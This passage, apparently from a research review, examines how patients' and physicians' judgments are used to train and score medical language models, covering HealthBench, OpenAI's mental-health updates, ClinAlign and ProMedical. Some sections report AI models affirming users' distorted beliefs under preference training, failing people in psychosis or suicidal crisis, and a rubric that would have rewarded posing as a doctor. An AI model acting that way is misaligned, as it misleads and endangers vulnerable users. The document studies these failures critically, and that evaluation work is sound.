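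Clinicians don't share a single standard that could replace the patients' rankings, either. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a reliable standard would be most useful. Professionals can also be swayed by good writing. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated language models' answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality they assessed.

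*When AI Colludes* (2026), a viewpoint by the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen in *JMIR Mental Health*, raises an objection to relying on patients. Psychiatrists learn that what patients say about themselves can be unreliable, often without any dishonesty. Someone facing compulsory detention may play down psychotic symptoms, while someone who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Depression and anxiety bring habits of thought such as expecting catastrophe. Clinicians therefore compare a patient's account with what they observe, what relatives report and how the illness usually develops. Psychiatry uses the term collusion for a clinician's simple acceptance of an unreliable account.

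Tahseen argues that training on preferences can produce something similar. She gives three conditions: nobody has assessed how reliable the input is, training rewards agreement with it, and nothing corroborates it. Ordinary preference training often meets all three. If a man writes that his colleagues are plotting against him, he may well prefer the reply that agrees with him, and training on his preference teaches the model to agree with the next person.

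Her main evidence is an analysis of about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, by researchers connected with Anthropic and the University of Toronto. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Tahseen cautions that users who leave ratings are not typical and that the researchers could not confirm that anyone had come to believe something false. She also describes her argument as conceptual and leaves future experiments to test whether involving clinicians makes models safer.

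Her objection applies only partly to the psychotherapy study. A patient who says that empathy matters more to them than autonomy is stating a preference, which a clinician has no obvious way to correct, unlike a denied symptom. The team also selected profiles for complete and consistent answers. This probably screened out some unreliable accounts, but it may also have excluded some of the most unwell people, whose needs a counselling model is most likely to get wrong.

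The objection is stronger when simulated patients judge safety. The researchers added that criterion because clinical practice demands it, but GPT-5 ranked the replies for safety while playing a patient, and clinicians labelled none of the training pairs. A person in crisis may be a poor judge of whether a reply has missed the crisis, and a model imitating that person may have the same weakness. GPT-5 also had only a short Reddit post to work from, so it could not check the writer's account.

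Tahseen proposes that clinicians write labelling rules for preference data, stating when raters should prefer a reply that questions an apparently distorted account to one that affirms it. Developers would publish the rules, measure how consistently raters apply them, and compare a model's behaviour before and after training on the resulting labels. She wants people with lived experience of mental illness to help oversee this work so that clinicians would not decide alone.

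MODPO uses separate labels for each criterion, so patients could rank replies on empathy, trust and autonomy while clinicians chose the safer reply in each pair, without any change to the formula. If each choice took three minutes, one clinician at the study's rate of $300 an hour could label a pair for each of the 2,379 training posts in about 119 hours, for roughly $36,000. Each post about suicide or self-harm would need several clinicians, and someone would have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

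## Physician feedback at OpenAI: HealthBench and ChatGPT

OpenAI collects clinicians' judgments on a far larger scale than the academic teams described so far. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by June 2026. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so even a small change in its answers reaches many people. OpenAI has published much more about how it uses physicians' judgments to test its models than about how it uses them in training.

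### How physicians' criteria become a score

OpenAI released HealthBench, the benchmark the CAPS team used to test its medical pairs, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations, and HLTH (2025) reported that it draws on 262 physicians from 60 countries, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, language models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people looking for weaknesses in existing models. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or health professional, and the model has to write the next reply. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and context-seeking (asking for information the user left out).

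The physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, or almost ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and might require a particular fact or penalise unexplained jargon. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judges which criteria each reply meets.

The score for a reply is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest sum it could have earned:

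$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, p_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}$$

Here $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a man writes that his chest feels tight and asks whether he should take an antacid. With an invented rubric of five criteria, two replies might do as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
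| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | met | met |
| Names other warning signs, such as pain in the arm | 7 | met | met |
| Explains that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike | 5 | met | not met |
| Avoids medical jargon | 3 | met | not met |
| Says he could also drive himself to hospital | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | 17/25 = 0.68 | 17/25 = 0.68 |

The replies get the same score even though only A contains dangerous advice, so HealthBench has the same weakness as other weighted sums. Its advantage is that physicians choose the weights for each conversation. Clear language can therefore count for much more when a frightened parent is asking than when a cardiologist is.

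Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. These axes are HealthBench's attributes, and developers can score each one separately using only its criteria. Safety and empathy have no axis, so a reply that misses an emergency may lose points under completeness or accuracy. Completeness covers nearly 40% of the criteria, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*. This favours long replies, because each additional sentence may meet another criterion.

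OpenAI announced that its models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark" (quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). This comparison is weak evidence of who would treat the patient better, because doctors don't normally answer strangers in long written messages, and a doctor who replies briefly loses points for everything left out.

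### HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional

Models improved quickly on HealthBench. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), published two months after the benchmark, reported that performance had doubled from the company's GPT-4o model to its o3 model. OpenAI had also released a harder subset, HealthBench Hard, containing 1,000 conversations on which models had low average scores. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) similarly keeps only those of its own clinical tasks on which three leading models average below 0.60. Selecting items this way leaves more room for improvement, but makes models look worse than they are on typical questions.

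HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. It tests help with a clinician's own work. Three things changed:

- Physicians wrote the conversations, which cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, as Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports.
- Physicians reviewed the material in several stages to settle disagreements, and OpenAI then selected examples for quality, representativeness and difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*.
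- The scoring adjusts for the length of the reply, which reduces the advantage of writing more.

The new test is also much smaller, with 525 cases.

An outside group has since run both tests. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project for comparing medical benchmarks, tried the original HealthBench on eight current models and dropped it because the scores no longer separated them well enough. The project kept HealthBench Professional and used it to test 22 models. These are some of the results for the ten models with the highest scores across the project's five benchmarks:

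| Type of case | Median score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 60.6 | 43.3 | 74.0 |
| Psychiatry | 49.4 | 23.0 | 70.2 |
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 | 62.5 |

Psychiatry had the lowest median score of the six specialties that *InclusionMed* names, and obstetrics had the highest. All ten models did better on patient communication than on any other kind of expertise, while safety and ethics ranked above only medical calculation. The rubrics for some categories may be stricter, so psychiatry's lower median doesn't necessarily mean that models know less psychiatry than obstetrics. Stricter rubrics are less likely to explain why models that rank close together overall can be more than 40 points apart on psychiatric cases. That gap is a good reason for a psychiatric service to ignore the overall score.

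OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the top two places in all six specialties, although they came fourth and fifth across the project's five benchmarks. They may be better at answering clinicians' questions. But OpenAI also wrote the test and develops its models with advice from the same network of physicians, so its models could have an advantage in matching those physicians' idea of a good answer, even when the test is run independently.

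The original HealthBench also contains few conversations about mental health. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, found 332 among the 5,000. Of these, 26.8% (about 89) concern postpartum depression, 4.5% (about 15) a suicidal crisis, 1.5% (about five) eating disorders and 0.9% (about three) psychosis. A model could get all the psychosis conversations badly wrong and its HealthBench score would barely change. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) separates out a mental health subset reviewed by clinicians and uses judges from more than one company, but selecting existing conversations can't add the missing cases.

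### How often physicians disagree about the same reply

OpenAI also had physicians do some of the marking to check the model judge, and it published their verdicts. For each verdict, a physician read a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, then marked the criterion as met or not met.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one reply. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

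Most replies met the criterion, which makes agreement by chance likely. Physicians marked "met" 77.0% of the time. Two physicians who marked at random in that proportion would agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is then approximately

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} = 0.36$$

The figure is approximate because 5.9% of the cases had three to five graders, and any split among them counts as a disagreement in the 22.5%. Counting each pair of graders separately gives a disagreement rate of about 22.0% and a kappa of 0.38.

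Both values make the physicians' agreement look slightly better than it is. Nearly every reply meets some of the criteria, so two physicians can agree on those without reading closely. Adjusting for this with the variances in the paper raises chance agreement to about 70% and lowers kappa to about 0.28. HelpSteer2's general raters initially had a weighted kappa of 0.47 to 0.49. The two kinds of kappa are only roughly comparable, but these figures give no evidence that physicians agree more than crowdworkers do.

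Borgohain and Mariathas then found that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and the identity of the criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The small share for physicians means that few are consistently strict or lenient. Seven had unusual marking patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Screening out unreliable raters, as the HelpSteer2 team did, would therefore barely reduce disagreement here. Physicians can still differ over particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each physician's reading of each criterion, about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion shifted to that term.

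Medical specialty didn't explain the disagreement either. None of the 300 comparisons between specialties showed a reliable difference in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians who seemed to be grading within their own field disagreed about as often as the rest, but each physician's field had to be guessed from the cases they received, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as noise, meaning that physicians react differently to particular cases and that one physician might mark the same case differently on another day. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the reply. The 81.8% therefore also includes differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't, on which both physicians may agree completely.

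Their figures allow a rough correction. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement between physicians then accounts for about 61% of the variation in the labels, which is still the largest part, but more than 20 of the 81.8 points come from real differences between replies.

A single physician's verdict is a weak label, and most HealthBench cases have only two verdicts. With an agreement of 0.38 for one rater, averaging would give a reliability of about 0.55 with two physicians and 0.75 with five. If physicians disagree because they hold two defensible views of good care, averaging can't resolve the disagreement. More raters would only give a more precise estimate of how many physicians hold each view.

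### Missing context and medical ambiguity

One finding suggests a cheaper remedy than hiring more physicians. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared the disagreement rates:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (reference) |
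| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. These odds are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 when context is missing and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. Physicians disagreed no more often on cases where medicine has no settled answer than on straightforward ones.

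Two physicians may have different views on a disputed treatment and still agree that a reply should mention the dispute. When a message leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician has to imagine the missing details, and a reply that suits one imagined patient may be dangerous for another.

HealthBench matches its shared criteria to the type of conversation, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this, so physicians may have disagreed more in the last group partly because they were applying harder criteria. The kind of uncertainty also explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so fuller case descriptions would leave most of it unchanged. They would also make the test of ChatGPT less realistic, since real patients often leave things out. A rubric can account for this by giving points to a reply that asks for the missing information.

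Disagreement among physicians also limits what the model judge can achieve, because no judge can match two physicians who disagree with each other. GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts with an average F1 score of 0.709, and physicians matched one another with scores from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. So the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

### The October 2025 update to ChatGPT

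HealthBench measures models but does not change them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a ChatGPT update that drew on clinicians' work. The update covered three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them contributed by doing one or more of four kinds of work:

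- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- analysing models' responses from a clinical point of view
- rating how safe the responses of different models were
- giving general guidance on OpenAI's approach

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad responses in each area, and had outside experts review them. One instruction is to avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. In the company's example, a user writes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear but tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. Tahseen's proposed labelling rules are meant to favour replies like this.

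OpenAI measured the result in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. An automated system graded responses to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The company also estimated the change in real use.

| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses from GPT-4o (responses rated) | Automated: compliant responses, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in non-compliant responses |
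|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The first two columns of results measure improvement over different models. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model before GPT-5. The automated tests compared it with the GPT-5 of August 15, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) confirms. On psychosis and mania, the share of non-compliant responses fell by 89% in the automated tests, from 73% to 8%, and by 39% in the clinicians' assessment. Both results can be correct because the baselines differ, so the gap between them does not show that the automated figure is too high.

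Even so, the baselines probably don't account for the whole gap. If clinicians and the automated system had used the same conversations and the same standard, the new model would have failed on 8% of the psychosis conversations by both measures. A 39% fall to 8% would put GPT-4o's failure rate at about 13%, compared with 73% for its successor, the August GPT-5. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives 5% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for the August GPT-5. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o was so much safer than its successor. More likely, the clinicians saw other conversations or applied a stricter standard. The rates for suicide and self-harm are closer, at 19% for GPT-4o and 23% for the August GPT-5.

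Clinicians could settle this by rating the August version too, or the automated system could grade GPT-4o. Absolute rates would also help, because a fall of 39% could mean a drop from 50% to about 30% of responses, or from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI chose the conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so neither the relative fall nor the absolute rates would measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

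The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, about as often as the physicians in HealthBench did. OpenAI calls this fair reliability. How far the agreement exceeds chance depends on how many responses the clinicians considered undesirable. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they considered half of the responses undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they considered a fifth undesirable.

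Disagreement of this kind doesn't necessarily cast doubt on the improvement, because random rating errors tend to make the two models look more alike. The real difference could be larger than the ratings show. A bias shared by the raters would be more serious. OpenAI describes them as independent clinicians, but they belong to a network OpenAI assembled, and other members of that network wrote ideal responses for the same project. Clinicians with a different view of good crisis care might have rated the two models differently.

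### Results from 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes work on warning signs that emerge gradually. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when ChatGPT should write a "safety summary" and how long to take it into account. These summaries are short notes about earlier conversations that the model can consult in rare cases of serious risk. In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these percentages are relative gains or percentage points.

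Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians in April, OpenAI had physicians try it in their daily work. They tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate, according to a company statement quoted by TechTarget. This is a much easier test than the difficult conversations in the October update, because routine requests seldom give a model a chance to do harm. The rating also combines safety and accuracy in a single judgment.

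For a more demanding comparison in the June post, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated these replies and those of several models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for making health decisions. OpenAI reports that across 3,500 reviewed responses, GPT-5.5 Instant, the model ChatGPT's free users get, scored higher than the physicians and the older models on all of these attributes. The panel also found that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when needed.

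Clinicians rated finished replies on five attributes, which makes this stronger evidence than a model judge's score on HealthBench. Its main weakness is that the panel could probably tell which replies came from a model. OpenAI doesn't mention disguising the style of the replies or equalising their length, and it reports no agreement figures for the panel. When one model wins on all five attributes, raters may also be scoring a single general impression five times. Separate scores are most informative when they differ, for instance if the physicians' replies had been less complete but more accurate.

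In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that addresses HealthBench's shortage of mental health cases. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) credits it to more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies, 18.2% are serious but less urgent, and the rest are not acute. That makes about 344 emergencies, compared with roughly 15 suicidal crises in HealthBench.

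Two experts independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is again worth from −10 to 10 points, but the criteria now cover empathy, respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, and whether the reply judges the urgency correctly. OpenAI also asked 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support what they valued in a reply, but only for non-acute conversations. It concluded that their views complement professional judgment but can't replace it on clinical and safety questions. MODPO would allow a similar division of labour between patients and clinicians. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the grading.

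Outside evidence partly supports OpenAI's account. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an evaluation in which simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 versions of models from several companies, in more than 50,000 conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, for example when a user asked for a story or a role-play about suicide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, but Transluce ran the tests. The evaluation can't establish whether clinicians' feedback caused the improvement.

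### What OpenAI discloses about training

OpenAI describes its evaluations in fair detail. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests using its public rubrics and scores, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not have done their analysis without the physicians' published verdicts. OpenAI covers training in only a few general sentences in its posts.

The October 2025 post lists further training of the model, or "post-training", among the steps that reduced unsafe responses, and adds that the taxonomies help teach the model. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that feedback from more than 260 physicians, who had by then reviewed over 600,000 outputs, had "directly informed model training, safety mitigations, and product iteration". According to the May post, mental health experts helped update the company's policies and training. In June, OpenAI described the physicians' feedback as a source of rubrics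 and evaluation criteria that help researchers measure progress. None of these posts names a training method or gives the number of clinicians' labels used in training.

The four kinds of work in the October update would suit different methods. Ideal responses could serve as examples for SFT. Safety ratings of several models' responses could become preference pairs for DPO or for a reward model. Clinicians' analyses could go into the taxonomies, which a model judge could then apply to new responses. In that case most of the training labels would come from a model, as they did in PsyCoPref. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which of these methods it used, so it's unclear how many of the 700,000 reviewed responses became training examples. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the company won't train models on conversations in ChatGPT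 for Clinicians.

The published results can't show how much clinicians' feedback adds, because every comparison is between whole models. GPT-5.5 Instant differs from its predecessors in many ways that have nothing to do with physicians, and OpenAI credits both general advances and the physicians' work. To measure the feedback's effect, the company would have to train the same model with and without it and show both versions to physicians who had not helped to develop either.

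If OpenAI trains its models on criteria like those in HealthBench, written by the same network of physicians, a high test score partly reflects practice with that kind of rubric. This would affect the physicians' ratings in June less than the model judge's scores, because the panel could notice faults that no rubric lists. Outside OpenAI, several teams have trained open models on physicians' rubrics and published their methods.

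## Training on criteria that physicians wrote or corrected: ClinAlign and ProMedical

A physician's score of 4 out of 5 applies only to the answer they rated. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the model writes, often hundreds of thousands of them. A reward model can supply these scores, but it has to infer from past ratings what the physicians were looking for. Physicians can instead state directly what a good answer to a question should contain, and a model judge then checks each new answer against those criteria. The physicians do this work once per question, however many answers the model writes.

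Three projects from 2026, all by teams in China and Hong Kong, train open models on criteria that physicians wrote or corrected. Physicians wrote only some of the criteria. In ClinAlign, a language model drafted the rubrics and physicians corrected them. In ProMedical, physicians corrected only samples. In ClinMPO, psychiatrists wrote one short rubric that applies to every question.

### From a rubric to a reward

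Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can use ibuprofen for back pain. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. An invented rubric for this question has three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The reward, like a HealthBench score, is the share of the 10 points that an answer earns.

All three projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. It converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

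$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the model writes four answers to the woman's question, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | Warns against ibuprofen (5) | Suggests asking a pharmacist about a safer painkiller (3) | Names signs of bleeding (2) | Reward | Advantage |
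|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 1.0 | 1.37 |
| B | met | not met | met | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| C | not met | met | met | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| D | not met | not met | met | 0.2 | −1.37 |

All four answers name the signs of bleeding, so that criterion adds 0.2 to every reward and the advantages would be the same without it. The model learns from a criterion only when some answers meet it and others don't, so a criterion's influence depends on how much the answers vary on it as well as on how many points it is worth.

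### ClinAlign: physicians correct GPT-5.1's rubrics

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, first tried a simpler method, SFT. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given the benchmark's rubrics, wrote three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, and the team trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on those answers. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement. The team concluded that imitation doesn't generalise and turned to reinforcement learning. They did not try reinforcement learning on the same 3,000 questions, so the pilot doesn't directly compare the two methods.

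For the main experiment, the team gathered 103,575 user questions, each with two answers, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical ones. The original users had already chosen the answer they preferred, but three physicians judged each pair again.

All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, and two out of three agreed on the rest. That means any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, while a physician agreed with the original user 60% to 64% of the time. Replacing a user with a physician therefore changed the label only somewhat more often than replacing one physician with another. The physicians' kappa was 0.47, close to what HelpSteer2's general raters reached before filtering. (With only two possible verdicts, 70% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.40, so the physicians could probably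 also declare a tie.)

GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked criteria that were wrong or vague and pointed out missing ones, and GPT-5.1 rewrote the rubric. A second physician checked the changes, and if the two physicians disagreed, the rubric went through another round. The team calls the resulting dataset HealthRubrics.

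The physicians settled 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round of review, 15.4% in the second and 9.3% in the third. These percentages don't measure how much the rubrics changed, since a rubric settled in the first round may have changed completely or not at all. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many criteria the physicians added, deleted or rewrote.

The 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours in total, at $24 an hour, or an average of 5.4 minutes per example. The average example had three preference judgments and 2.7 reviews. If the hours cover all the physicians' work, each judgment or review took less than a minute on average. If they cover only the reviews, each review took about two minutes. Either way, the physicians had little time to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria, so many of their corrections were probably light.

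### From 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

Even light review costs money for each question, so the team looked for criteria that recur. They first classified questions by four features:

- urgency: not urgent, possibly urgent, or an emergency
- uncertainty: the question contains enough information, the user could supply what is missing, or only an examination in person could
- the user's expertise: layperson or professional
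- the task, with 21 types such as medication safety, test results and mental health support

GPT-5.1 grouped similar questions to propose task types. Physicians chose the final list and added a type for guidance before and after operations and other procedures, which the model had largely missed.

GPT-5.1 then sorted the rubrics into the 29 categories. Within each category, a program grouped similar criteria, and GPT-5.1 summarised about 60 of them at a time in one sentence. It repeated this up to three times until only a few candidate principles were left. Physicians edited and merged these into 119 principles, called HealthPrinciples. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, so the 119 principles condense roughly 50,000 to 140,000 criteria. An unusual correction by one physician, perhaps about a rare drug interaction, is unlikely to be reflected in them.

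Suppose a parent writes that a child has a fever and a rash and asks what to do at home. GPT-5.1 might classify the question as possibly urgent, dependent on an examination, and from a layperson. One principle for possibly urgent questions is to explain the possible danger calmly and give next steps in order, including when to seek emergency care. A principle for questions that depend on an examination is to admit what nobody can know without one. GPT-5.1 could use these principles to write checks such as "lists the symptoms that mean the child needs an ambulance" and "says that a description is not enough to diagnose a rash".

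Each question draws on an average of 22.9 principles, which GPT-5.1 turns into 7 to 20 criteria. The team produced rubrics for 16,872 more medical questions this way, and no physician had to read them.

### What the physicians' corrections added

The team trained Qwen3 4B on several versions of the rubrics. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged the answers during training. The team tested the trained models on HealthBench; LLMEval-Med, a set of medical questions drawn from health records and expert-written cases; and Arena-Hard-v2, which contains difficult everyday requests and a creative writing section.

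| Model and training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med: reasoning | LLMEval-Med: safety and ethics | Arena-Hard-v2: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Rubrics corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| Rubrics from the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
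| Rubrics from the principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, before training | 15.0 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 67.0 | 34.9 |
| Rubrics from the principles, 16,872 more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

The best-known result is Qwen3 30B-A3B's score of 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it takes little compute to run. It scored higher than OpenAI's o3 (31.6%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (18.5%) and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (15.1%). Baichuan-M2, a medical model of similar size, scored slightly higher, at 34.7%. Most of the comparison models date from 2025, and several of them had no special training for medical conversations.

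On HealthBench Hard, Qwen3 4B gained 16.0 points from training on the draft rubrics and 17.7 from training on the corrected ones. The 1.7-point difference could well be chance, especially since the test has 1,000 conversations and the paper gives a single result for each version. The corrections look more valuable on the full HealthBench, where they added 4.1 points, and on medical reasoning, where the drafts brought no gain and the corrected rubrics brought 6.9 points. Lyu and colleagues write that the physicians' work made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but on safety and ethics, their only separate safety score, the corrected rubrics did 3.6 points worse than the drafts.

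This comparison measures the effect of the physicians' editing but not of their preferences, which GPT-5.1 was given when it wrote the drafts. To measure the effect of those preferences, the team would have to train on drafts based on the original users' preferences and on drafts written without any preferences. Physicians and users disagreed on more than a third of the pairs, so these drafts might differ noticeably from the physician-based ones. They might also be nearly the same, because GPT-5.1 can write, without being given a preference, that an answer about chest pain should mention an ambulance.

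Rubrics based on the principles did about as well on HealthBench as the physician-corrected rubrics for the same questions, and a little worse on the other tests. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that the principles preserve what the physicians taught. It could equally mean that correcting the rubrics for individual questions mattered little. Testing rubrics based on 119 principles written by GPT-5.1 alone would help decide between these explanations.

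It is also unclear how many of the rubrics the model learned from. Training usually stopped helping within 20 steps, with a batch size of 64. If a batch holds 64 questions, 20 steps cover at most 1,280 questions, less than a fifth of HealthRubrics. That would be hard to reconcile with another of the team's experiments, in which scores kept rising as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000 with the same amount of computing.

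Training on draft rubrics for medical questions raised Qwen3 4B's creative writing score from 13.2 to 50.5. Medical criteria are very unlikely to have taught it to write stories. It more likely learned to follow instructions closely and to give fuller, better organised answers, which a judge rewards on almost any subject. GPT-5.1, which drafted the rubrics, was told to cover completeness and clarity as well as safety, factual accuracy and the handling of uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues welcome the result as a gain in general usefulness, which it may be, but it also suggests that much of the improvement on HealthBench isn't specifically clinical.

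Some of the benefit doesn't require training. The team offers the principles as a tool that a model can use to classify a question, write a rubric and revise its draft answer. Models using the tool without further training scored higher on HealthBench Hard, though the gains levelled off after a few revisions.

### ProMedical: 50,000 examples and a few corrected batches

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the rubrics in *ProMedical* around safety, which has no separate category in the ClinAlign rubrics. The team works at the healthcare branch of iFLYTEK, a Chinese company known for speech recognition.

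They began with 823,703 questions and instructions from nine public medical datasets. After removing near-duplicates and items that DeepSeek-R1 rated as too easy or too hard, they had 51,990 left. Three models (Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1) wrote the answers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each question, following instructions from medical experts and a set of worked examples. GPT-4.1 then judged which criteria each answer met.

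In each round, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500 rubrics, about 1% of the dataset, and Gemini received the corrected rubrics as additional examples in the next round. By the end, 96.4% of Gemini's rubrics passed the experts' review, and GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. A model wrote nearly all of the rubrics and another model labelled the answers, although Geng and colleagues call the rubrics "physician-derived".

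One published correction shows what the experts could contribute. A user began a question about an aunt's liver cancer with "If you are a doctor". Gemini's rubric treated disclosing that the answer came from an AI as a serious fault, because it broke the role the user had asked for. The expert objected that this disclosure is a safety requirement. The revised rubric treats it as safe and gives credit for a professional, compassionate tone. Training with the old rubric would have rewarded models for posing as doctors.

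### How ProMedical protects safety

Each rubric has three parts:

- Proficiency: weighted criteria for accuracy, completeness and other basic requirements. The weights add up to 1, and most lie between 0.02 and 0.05.
- Excellence: bonus criteria, for example for empathy or especially clear logic.
- Safety: a list of serious faults, such as dangerous advice or invented facts.

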